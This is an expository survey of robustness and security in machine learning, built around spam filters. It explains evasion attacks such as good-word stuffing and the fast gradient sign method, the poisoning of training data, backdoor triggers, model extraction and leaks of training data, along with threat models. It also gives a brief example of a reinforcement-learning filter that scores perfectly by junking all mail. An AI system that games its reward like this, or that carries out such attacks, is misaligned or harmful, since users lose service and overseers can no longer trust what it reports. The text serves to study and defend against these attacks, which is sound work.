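# Robustness and security of machine learning systems in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

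## Three kinds of learning and how learned systems fail

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from data, or from trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer writes. The resulting program is called a model. People use models to sort email, read medical scans, steer vehicles and hold conversations. Besides accuracy, engineers want these systems to have robustness and security. A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, and secure if an adversary cannot make it, or the system around it, do what its owners forbid. The two properties overlap when an adversary causes the change, but a system can have either without the other.

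The email spam filter shows most of the difficulties in miniature. Spam detectors were among the earliest uses of machine learning in computer security and therefore, as the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes, the earliest to come under attack. One of them, SpamBayes, is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts from messages that people have already sorted into spam and "ham", the trade's word for legitimate mail, and gives every word w a spam score:

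score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. If the set has equal numbers of spam and ham messages, the word's score is the fraction of messages containing it that were spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe the remaining steps in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The filter moves the score of a rare word towards a preset value, because a few occurrences are weak evidence. It then combines the scores of the most significant words in a new message into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message ham if this number is 0.15 or below, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

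### Learning from a sample

SpamBayes only counts words. Most modern systems learn by reducing a loss, which is a number for how bad a prediction is. The crudest loss for a spam filter is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one; in practice engineers prefer a smooth version that also penalises misplaced confidence. What they would like to make small is the expected loss over all the mail the filter will ever meet. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, this is the population risk:

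R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

where x is a message, y its correct label, f the model and ℓ the loss. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows the distribution that future mail will come from. So training works on a substitute, the average loss over the n examples at hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

A model can reduce this average to zero by memorising its examples, which would be useless. The standard check is to keep some labelled messages out of training and measure the loss on those. If that loss is also low, the model has done more than memorise its training examples.

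Held-out messages come from the same collection as the training messages, so testing on them supports a conclusion about future mail only if future mail comes from the same distribution. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) state in *Machine Learning Robustness* that success under this assumption provides no guidance on how a model will handle data from outside the distribution. They still consider such success necessary, since a model that fails on familiar data will most likely fail on unfamiliar data too.

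Held-out accuracy can also mislead when conditions do not change, because it is an average over typical messages. A filter could classify 99 per cent of them correctly even if almost every spam message could be reworded to get past it, since those rewordings rarely appear in the sample and so barely affect the average. The 2020 survey reports supporting evidence from a 2014 comparison of two standard kinds of classifier, a linear support vector machine and logistic regression. The two were equally accurate on ordinary mail, but logistic regression performed better when an attacker who knew the models added the most effective innocent-looking words to spam, a difference that could not be seen from the ordinary test.

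### Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

Researchers usually classify learning methods by what the learner learns from. But Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that some methods fit none of the categories cleanly in *Odyssey*, a report on machine-learning security from the research organisation MITRE.

In supervised learning, the learner receives pairs of objects and labels and finds a function that assigns labels to new objects. The task is called classification if the labels form a finite set, such as spam and ham, and regression if they range over a continuum, such as prices. Labels are usually harder to get than the objects themselves. For a spam filter, for example, someone has to read each message to label it. Failure is easy to define because the model's answer can be compared with the right one, but some errors are worse than others. Losing a job offer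 to the spam folder is worse than seeing one more advertisement in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues point out that, for the user, a legitimate message marked "unsure" is nearly as bad as one marked spam.

In unsupervised learning, the learner looks for structure in unlabelled data. It may estimate the distribution that produced the data, or group similar data points into clusters. A mail provider could cluster incoming messages by wording, so that a new spam campaign would show up as a dense cluster before anyone had labelled its messages. Winder and colleagues observe that the problem is less precisely defined than the supervised one, which makes success harder to evaluate. Without labels to check against, a clustering fails only relative to some use. If it groups a fraud campaign with a bank's newsletter, it has failed for the mail provider's purpose, though it may still be a good summary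 of which messages share vocabulary.

Self-supervised learning is the large-scale form of unsupervised learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual method, which is to hide part of the data and train the model to produce the missing part, so that the data supply their own labels. Developers use this for pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Large language models begin this way. The loss is again well defined, since it measures how badly the model predicts the missing text, but hardly anyone wants the predictions for their own sake. People want to build other systems on the model. A fault in the pretraining data may therefore do no visible harm until it surfaces in one of those systems,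 for example a spam filter made by another firm.

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed data set with an environment. At each step t the learner, or agent, observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ; the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward large, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

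maximise E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The subscript π marks the difference between reinforcement learning and the other two kinds. As Zhao stresses, the agent's actions change the data it will see next. For example, a mail filter might choose between delivering a message and junking it, and lose a point whenever the user complains. If its policy junks everything from unknown senders, the user never opens those messages and so never complains, and the filter never collects the evidence that it was wrong.

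A reinforcement learning agent can fail by getting a low total reward, perhaps because an early mistake led it into states that training never covered. Less obviously, it can fail even when it does exactly what the reward specifies. If users never complain about mail they do not see, for example, the imaginary filter can get a perfect score by junking everything.

### Networks and gradients

Most current systems of all three kinds are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers as input, computes weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training adjusts the weights, and a large network has billions of them.

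To decide which way to adjust the weights, engineers compute the gradient of the loss, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, the same procedure can increase expected reward instead.

Nothing in the calculus restricts it to weights. One can hold the weights fixed and ask how the loss would change if the input changed. An attacker who knows the network can compute that gradient and step along it, so that the loss goes up. In its simplest form, the fast gradient sign method, the recipe is a single line:

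x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Each number in the input moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error more. An altered image may look unchanged to a person even though the network classifies it differently. Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups, working independently in 2013, with showing that such gradient methods find these inputs effectively for both linear models and neural networks.

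Spam is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't add a fraction of a word to an email. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack that gets around this in two stages. The attacker takes gradient steps on the numerical features that a filter extracts from a message, then looks for real words that would produce those features when added. The method worked on traditional filters even when the attacker knew little or nothing about the particular filter.

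### How a spam filter goes wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. New slang is one example. SpamBayes has no counts for a word that has just come into fashion, so it assigns the word a preset score, and a message full of such words provides little evidence for classifying it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it affects both spam and legitimate mail.

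An adversarial example is an input that an adversary designs to make a model err. An evasion attack uses such inputs and leaves the trained model unchanged. Spammers have practised evasion for as long as spam filters have existed. Lowd and Meek described the "good word" attack in 2005. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that the spammer appends words common in ordinary email until the evidence that the message is legitimate outweighs the evidence that it is spam. In SpamBayes, enough low-scoring words lower the whole message's score. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) lists other disguises that have fooled a filter of the same statistical family, including swapping in synonyms and putting spaces inside words that are typical of spam.

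*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that if the same attachment part appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last one. He filled an earlier, invisible part with the names of reputable websites, which only the filter would see. Definitions of "adversarial example", including the NIST taxonomy's, often require the altered input to stay close to the original. A spammer doesn't need to meet this requirement, because the rest of the message can look like anything as long as the reader gets the sales pitch.

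Poisoning is an attack on a model's training data. Gmail's users can report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from their reports. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly file such reports in bulk about their own spam, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail in their favour. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figure for how far any of them succeeded.

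Nelson and colleagues measured what poisoning can do to SpamBayes, using the opposite tactic. Their attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary, which the victim correctly files as spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "agenda" appears in 50 of the ham and 10 of the spam. The formula gives it a score of 10/60, or about 0.17. Adding 100 dictionary messages to the spam raises the score to 0.68. A rarer word, found in five ham messages and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.95 (before the correction for rare words). Legitimate mail starts to look like spam, and the user switches the filter off. In the experiments, about 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter worthless to most users. That percentage somewhat understates how much text the attacker has to send, because dictionary messages are enormous. When they made up 2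 per cent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an early demonstration on images in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. A spammer could similarly get a few hundred messages containing a meaningless string labelled as legitimate. The filter would learn to treat the string as strong evidence that a message is legitimate, but its accuracy on ordinary mail would not change because ordinary mail doesn't contain the string.

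Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Regular retraining on recent mail is the obvious way to handle new slang, and Lowd and Meek suspected it was also the only effective defense against good words. But the dictionary attack requires a filter that retrains on whatever mail arrives, so retraining to fix shift and evasion exposes the filter to poisoning.

These failures may be one problem or several that look alike. In SpamBayes they all act through the same word counts, and each exploits or suffers from the gap between the sample the model was fitted to and the conditions it works in. If this gap is the underlying problem, a method that helps against slang should also help against spammers, and findings about classifiers should carry over to clustering and to reinforcement learning agents. But the failures also differ in ways that may matter. Unlike slang, spammers study the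 filter and try again, and a poisoned model is faulty before it reads any new messages.

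## What robustness means and how it is measured

A buyer learns little from hearing that a spam filter is robust, because the filter might cope well with new slang and still miss any message with spaces inside its telltale words. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers on robustness and found the notion "ill-defined". The general definition they report requires a model's performance to be insensitive to errors in its parameters. It does not mention the input, although both main branches of research they identify concern changes to the input.

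### Four things to name

In everyday speech, robustness belongs to a single thing, such as a coffee machine that rarely breaks down. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat it as a relation between a target, which must stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A claim of robustness also needs a domain, the range of changes that count, and a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move. In lightly simplified notation, the target T is robust if

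d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

where Tₘ is the value the target would take if someone set the modifier to m, D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d is the distance between the two values.

For a spam filter, the target could be the share of mail it sorts correctly, and the modifier could be the wording of incoming spam. The domain could be inserting spaces into up to five words, and the tolerance could be two percentage points. If the filter sorts 97 per cent of ordinary mail correctly, it is robust as long as no permitted insertion takes it below 95 per cent. The same filter may fail the test if the domain also includes replacing words with synonyms. Robust statistics studies poisoning, where the modifier is the training data, and the theory of robust decision processes covers cases where the modifier is an agent's environment.

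The words "for every m" make this a strict definition, because one bad case anywhere in the domain violates it. Freiesleben and Grote state that an unlikely case counts as much as a likely one. Much therefore depends on what the domain includes. They see little sense in a universal domain, because every model's performance drops on some data. In practice, users are often unsure what to include. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) starts from this uncertainty and studies learning when the range of changes has some slack at its edge. Confusingly, it calls this slack "tolerance".

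For Freiesleben and Grote, tolerance depends on the stakes. They would allow much less variation from a model that supports clinical decisions than from one that catches email from fraudulent academic publishers. Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the same scheme, but they call a model robust if changes within the domain do not degrade its performance below a permitted level. This change is useful because the original definition would count a filter as unstable if it did much better on altered mail, and engineers rarely want to know about that kind of instability.

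### From average loss to the worst case

There are four standard ways to express a model's performance as an expected loss. The first is the population risk of the previous section, with P as the distribution that supplied the training data:

R₁(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nothing changes here, so R₁ is only a baseline. The second measure replaces P with one shifted distribution Q, such as next year's mail:

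R₂(f) = E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Engineers can estimate R₂ with an ordinary test set if they can collect and label data from Q. Ben Braiek and Khomh list several scores that compare the result with performance on the original data. The simplest divides accuracy on the shifted data by accuracy on the original data, so a fall from 95 per cent to 76 per cent gives a score of 0.8. Another, effective robustness, measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy on the original data, using the relationship between the two accuracies across a large set of other models.

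The third measure covers a whole set 𝒬 of distributions, for instance the mail of every country a provider serves, and takes the worst:

R₃(f) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Training a model to keep this number low is a case of distributionally robust optimisation. The method is also studied outside machine learning, and the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) cites work on investment portfolios, insurance and control engineering.

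In the fourth measure, the worst change can differ from one input to the next. Let U(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself:

R₄(f) = E_P[ max over x′ in U(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes this as replacing the ordinary error with the maximum error over a set of neighbouring perturbations. For images, this set, U(x), is commonly a ball around the original. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the ball by a radius ε and a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel.

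An invented example shows how the four differ. A filter receives 100 spam messages and misses 2 if they are unaltered, 10 if every spammer puts spaces inside telltale words, and 15 if every spammer swaps in synonyms. Counting each miss as a loss of 1, R₁ is 0.02, R₂ is 0.10 with spaces as the shift, and R₃ over the three conditions is 0.15. For R₄, each spammer uses whichever version gets their own message through, so the filter misses every message that succeeds in at least one version. If there are 22 of these, R₄ is 0.22.

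R₄ cannot be lower than R₃ in this example, because spammers do at least as well by choosing a disguise for each message as by using one disguise for all of them. But the four measures form a scale of severity only when their ranges of change match. R₂ can be lower than R₁ if next year's spam is cruder. R₃ can exceed R₄ if 𝒬 includes a more drastic change than U permits, such as spam in a new language. If 𝒬 contains every distribution that spammers could produce by altering each message within U, then R₃ and R₄ are equal.

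Even R₄ is an average over inputs. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the adversary chooses how to disguise a message that has been drawn at random from P. In the example, 78 messages are caught in every version. A spammer who can also choose the original message will send one of the other 22 and get through every time. A low R₄ therefore means limited damage from attackers who must work with a typical input, but much less protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

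Robustness is also hard to compute. An image has far too many permitted versions to check them all, so researchers usually run an attack and record the worst version it finds. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, stress that an attack's success rate is only an estimate of robustness. A weak attack will make the model look more robust than it is.

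### Random changes and chosen changes

Natural robustness is robustness to changes not intended to cause failure, such as noise, weather or new users. Adversarial robustness is robustness to the worst change an adversary can choose within stated limits. The same change can be natural or adversarial. Ben Braiek and Khomh give sunglasses on a face as an example of an adversarial alteration, but most people who wear sunglasses are not trying to make a system fail. R₂ and R₃ suit natural changes, and R₄ suits adversarial ones.

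The two can be very far apart even when the individual changes are the same size. Take a filter that computes a linear score from 1,000 numerical inputs and treats a positive score as spam:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Each of the 1,000 inputs has a weight of +1 or −1 and may move by 0.1 in either direction. If coin tosses decide the directions, each input changes the score by +0.1 or −0.1, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01. The variances of independent changes add up, so the total change has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. An attacker who knows the weights can instead choose every direction to lower the score, which then drops by 100.

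Suppose a spam message scores 20. Random moves would bring the score down to zero only if at least 600 of the 1,000 contributions were negative. That is as likely as getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than one in a billion. The attacker can bring the score down to zero by moving each input by 0.02.

With n inputs and moves of size ε, chosen signs shift the score by εn. Random signs mostly cancel, and what remains typically has size ε√n. The ratio is therefore √n: 10 for a hundred inputs and 1,000 for a million. For unequal weights the general ratio is

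( |w₁| + … + |wₙ| ) / √( w₁² + … + wₙ² )

which reaches √n when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1 when a single weight does all the work. Compared with noise, an attacker gains most against a model that spreads its evidence thinly over many inputs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to argue that adversarial examples do not come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6 per cent. The error rate rose to 99 per cent when the fast gradient sign method was used to move each pixel by a quarter of its full range. People can still read digits after changes of that size.

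Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the square-root relationship still holds when the boundary between two classes curves only slightly. In a space of d dimensions, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that alters the label to have the same effect. Their estimates fitted several deep image classifiers well. They also showed that the factor is about √(d/m) for an attacker who can choose the best change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. If m is one per cent of d, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as large as the smallest one, and a change of that size may still be invisible in a picture.

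A good result under random noise is therefore weak evidence about R₄. Training on noisy data does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, and the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits, compared with 89 per cent without that training.

A change in a model's output is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. If someone edits a spam message until it is a harmless newsletter, the filter should let it through. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition in its analysis of linear classifiers. When the model's boundary and the true one are parallel, an adversarial example exists between them if the input lies closer to the model's boundary than to the true one. Any choice of U(x) therefore includes an assumption about which changes leave the correct label unchanged.

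### Accuracy, generalisation and reliability

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a case that shows how these ideas differ. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The negative examples come from one public collection and the positive ones from another. The two collections happen to differ in how much space shows above the patients' shoulders, and the model learns to use this difference.

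Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular set of data, and here it is excellent. Generalisation, strictly, means a low error on new data from the same distribution. The model also achieves this, because the held-out images come from the same two collections. Vandenburgh uses "reliability" to mean a high proportion of correct outputs. Whether the model is reliable at the hospital depends on how patients there stand, and Vandenburgh allows that it might work reasonably well. However, it clearly lacks robustness to the patient's position.

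Like Ben Braiek and Khomh, Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness requires generalisation. Some researchers use "generalisation" to cover data from other distributions too, which brings it closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that this usage does not specify which distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. They also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, which assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. That relation can change. For example, loss of smell was a clear sign of Covid in 2020 but a much weaker one by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated.

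Not all researchers hold that robustness requires generalisation. Vandenburgh points out that if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right nearly all the time. If the model calls everyone healthy, no alteration to an X-ray can change its answer. Tibo and colleagues postulate that a classifier that always gives the same answer is maximally robust. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, likewise call a model robust even if it does very poorly on both training and test data, since its performance is consistent. Such a model is also robust under Freiesleben and Grote's formula, because its accuracy stays equally low, but they add that an analysis of robustness is meaningful only for a model that already generalises well enough.

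Tibo and colleagues have a reason to keep the two properties apart, which is that they can then state exactly how one contributes to the other. Let a be the model's accuracy on ordinary data, e the probability that a random perturbation changes the true label, and δ the probability that it changes the model's answer. Then

accuracy on perturbed data ≥ a − e − δ

If a model is 95 per cent accurate, and perturbations change the true label 1 per cent of the time and the model's answer 3 per cent of the time, the model will be right on at least 91 per cent of perturbed inputs. A constant model never changes its answer, so its rate of answer changes, δ, is zero, but this lower bound still cannot exceed its original accuracy. The guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random from a stated distribution, not an attacker who picks the worst one.

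This separation helps with diagnosis because it shows whether a poor result under changed conditions comes from instability or from a model that was never any good. For someone who has to rely on the model, it is safer to require a minimum level of performance, such as 90 per cent accuracy under every condition in the domain. A uniformly poor model fails that requirement and also scores badly on R₁ to R₄, but its ratio of shifted to original accuracy is a perfect 1. A score that ranks the constant model first cannot be used to choose between models unless accuracy is considered too, even if, as *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues, measuring robustness through accuracy and similar scores lacks a theoretical justification.

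Too strong a demand for stability also leads to the constant model. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that classifies handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the model labels an image a 2, it must also label every image within some fixed distance a 2. Suppose also that one can gradually turn any realistic image into any other, passing only through realistic images. If we start from a 2 and move towards a 3 in steps shorter than the fixed distance, the label must stay the same at each step, so the model ends up labelling the 3 a 2. A label can therefore meet the demand only if the model gives it to every input or to none.

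The assumption about gradual steps may not hold, since there may be no realistic images between some digits, but Hornischer derives a similar result from other principles without it. He considers letting the protected distance vary between inputs, or requiring stability only with high probability. R₄ avoids the problem because it is an average, so a model can fail near its boundary and still have a low R₄ if few inputs lie there.

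### Which changes should count

No model can withstand every change, so it seems reasonable to require only that it withstand those likely to occur in use. Freiesleben and Grote note that an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus can ignore adversarial attacks, but the maker of a self-driving car cannot. Tocchetti and colleagues report that natural perturbations are more likely than adversarial ones to occur in the real world, which on this view is a reason to deal with them first.

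The probability of a change is hard to estimate when an adversary chooses it. In the linear example, fewer than one in a billion random changes lower the score by 20, but a spammer who knows the weights makes such a change in every message. Records of past mail cannot show how often this will happen, because the spammer picks the change for its effect on this particular filter. People who adapt to a model need not be malicious. Freiesleben and Grote mention loan applicants who make small financial transactions to raise their credit scores.

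Vandenburgh offers a version of the view that handles this better. It uses the "safety" condition from the theory of knowledge, under which a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been wrong. Only near possibilities count, meaning those similar to how things actually are, however rarely they have occurred. An attack that anyone with a laptop could launch tomorrow is arguably near even if nobody has tried it. Vandenburgh argues that concerns about adversarial robustness fit the same condition.

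Likelihood, including whether anyone has a motive to attack, can therefore help decide what belongs in the domain. Once the domain includes an adversary, the changes they can make should not be weighted by how often those changes occur naturally. Assuming the full worst case may still be too pessimistic, because few attackers have perfect control over what reaches the model. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* finds that robust learning becomes easier against a "smoothed" adversary, whose choices are partly random. A real attacker's control depends on their access, knowledge and budget, which cannot be determined from test data alone.

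## What security means for a learned system

A spam filter that sorts mail correctly under every condition in its domain may still reveal private messages from its training data. The measures R₁ to R₄ would miss this leak because they count only wrong verdicts. Security covers such leaks as well as wrong verdicts. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe it as protecting assets from attackers. An asset may be an inbox, a private message or the filter itself. A security goal is a requirement whose violation would partly or wholly compromise an asset. A threat model describes the attackers' motives and abilities.

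Whether an act violates a system's security depends on rules that people set. Copying a model's weights is theft if the owner keeps them secret, but normal use if the owner has published them for anyone to download. Anyone who calls a system secure therefore has to say what it protects, which rules apply and who might try to break them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long sorted its goals under these three headings, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, applied them to machine learning.

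Confidentiality means that only people with permission can obtain certain information. For a learned system, this includes the model and its training data. A company that sells predictions over the internet may keep its model's weights secret, but each prediction reveals something about them. Suppose the model returns an exact linear score from 1,000 inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

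A customer can copy a linear model with 1,000 weights by querying it 1,001 times. An input of all zeros returns the bias b. Setting x₁ to 1 and everything else to zero returns w₁ + b, which reveals w₁, and the same method recovers each of the other weights. Large networks are much harder to copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible, and even building a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. Still, researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through specially crafted queries, and a rough copy may be enough for an attacker to plan another attack.

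Training records can leak too. A language model that has memorised a passage may complete it when given its opening words, including any email addresses and phone numbers. To measure this, researchers plant "canaries", made-up strings that are easy to recognise, in the training data and then try to make the model produce them. Vassilev and colleagues note that the more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles step by step, starting from a single sentence.

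An attack on integrity forces an error, often one the attacker chose. Papernot and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pattern printed on glasses frames made a face-recognition model misclassify the wearer. An unsupervised model may instead produce a meaningless representation of its input, and a reinforcement learning agent may act unintelligently given the state of its environment.

Availability means that legitimate users can get timely service. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that take a network unusually large amounts of energy or time to process, and the attacker needs only the ability to send queries. Barreno and colleagues had earlier described a similar attack on email. Filters that analyse images can take much longer to process them than text, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many images. Papernot and colleagues consider availability ill-defined for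 a model in isolation, but meaningful for the system around it. For example, images that make self-driving cars stop could block a motorway even though each car's model responds promptly.

Researchers distinguish attacks on integrity from attacks on availability in different ways. For Barreno and colleagues, integrity attacks work through false negatives, such as spam that reaches the inbox, and availability attacks usually work through false positives, such as legitimate mail in the spam folder. If a company poisoned a filter to block one rival's bid, Barreno and colleagues would call this an attack on availability. Under the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, it fits better under integrity, because the attacker has forced a chosen output for a chosen message. Both groups would count the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the whole filter useless, as an attack on availability.

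### Building a threat model

A mail provider that wants to know whether its filter is secure against commercial spammers has to start with their goal. Commercial spammers want to deliver advertisements, and any advertisement that gets through will do. A fraudster who must get one particular invoice past one company's filter has a harder task, because no other message would serve the purpose.

The provider must then decide what to assume the spammer knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. A spammer can open an account with the provider and see which test messages arrive, so a threat model that allows no feedback would underestimate the spammer. Relying on the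 weights staying secret would also be risky. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies put compressed models on smartphones, where attackers may be able to reverse-engineer them. An attacker with similar training data can also train a substitute model and test attacks on it first. When in doubt, Barreno and colleagues overestimate the attacker's abilities, as is common in security research.

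The next part of the threat model is the set of actions the attacker can take. Our spammer can write any message and report their own spam as legitimate, but cannot edit the filter's code. For attacks on training data, it matters whether the attacker can choose the labels as well as the examples. If employees label every message by hand, the attacker probably cannot choose the labels.

Resources set how often and how heavily the attacker can use these actions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

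1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts sounds secure, but 100 attempts give the spammer a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The provider can reduce k without touching the model by closing accounts that send suspicious messages. For poisoning, the key resource is the share of the training data under the attacker's control. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li, who showed that an attacker with arbitrary control over a share β of the examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if

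β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10 per cent, this share is about 9.1 per cent. The result describes the worst case, so a poisoner who controls a smaller share may still seriously damage a particular filter, as the dictionary attack did with 1 per cent.

The provider also has to state who moves first and whether the interaction repeats. A spammer can adapt to a filter that is fixed before the message is written. Retraining every night lets the provider respond to yesterday's spam, but risks letting the spammer poison the training data.

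### Sorting attacks by method and by place

These parts let us compare attacks that look unrelated. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only exploits the finished model, which roughly matches the distinction between poisoning and evasion. They also distinguish attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, and targeted attacks, which concern a particular input, from indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class. The axes are independent, so there are eight types of attack. Their examples for a spam filter, sorted by the first two axes, are as follows.

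| | Integrity: spam reaches the inbox | Availability: the user cannot find wanted mail |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages that share words with a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam containing ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam with synonyms or altered headers | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

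Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative integrity attack with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends a harmless message with the words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine distinct words, so a filter that only records which words occur treats them as identical. If it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will be more likely to accept the pitch. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain on the harmless message before the attacker sends the pitch, and it may also fail if the pitch contains a strong sign of spam such as "Viagra".

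Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components. They suspected that an attacker who wants to disrupt a service without influencing its training has easier ways to do so. The forged-address attack in the table supports this, since it doesn't depend on fooling the filter.

Papernot and colleagues treat the model as one stage in a pipeline and ask where an attacker can intervene. In a self-driving car, a camera records the road, software turns the recording into numbers, a model labels a traffic sign, and another system brakes in response. An attacker could alter the sign, tamper with the numbers, corrupt the model or change the label before it reaches the brakes. Training has its own pipeline, where an attacker may insert or modify examples or tamper with the learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the attacker may modify the environment in which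 the agent learns.

What an attacker has to achieve depends on where they can intervene. Someone who can change the numbers that enter the model can use the fast gradient sign method directly. Someone who can only change an object in front of the camera needs an alteration that survives differences in lighting and angle. Papernot and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts and found that the model still misclassified the photographs.

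### What an attacker may send

Even if an attacker can only submit inputs to a finished model, the threat model must specify which inputs are allowed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five cases, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given example and in what conditions the submitted input must meet.

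In the strictest case, the indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker is given an example drawn from the ordinary data and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given example, but the changes can be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that compares their video with the original. Viewers notice the changes but accept them because they want to watch the match.

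A non-suspicious input can be anything that would look or sound real to a person. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from an area where cameras search for their faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. Any of them may try to enter in any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues also describe an advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant. They concede that this attack needs additional assumptions, such as a device that doesn't confirm the commands aloud.

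With a content-constrained input, the attacker can build anything from scratch as long as it carries the required payload. Spam has to deliver its sales pitch, and malware has to run and do its damage. Malware authors can choose from a huge range of code, and the more sophisticated authors already write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the routine that decrypts it. When the input is unconstrained, the attacker can present anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold up whatever works, because nobody else is watching. Gilmer and colleagues cite a report that such an attack succeeded against the iPhone X.

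Which case applies therefore depends partly on the people near the system, such as the stream's audience, who side with the attacker, or the guards, who side with the defender. If the guards leave, the banned group can use masks that would fool no human, and the non-suspicious case becomes unconstrained.

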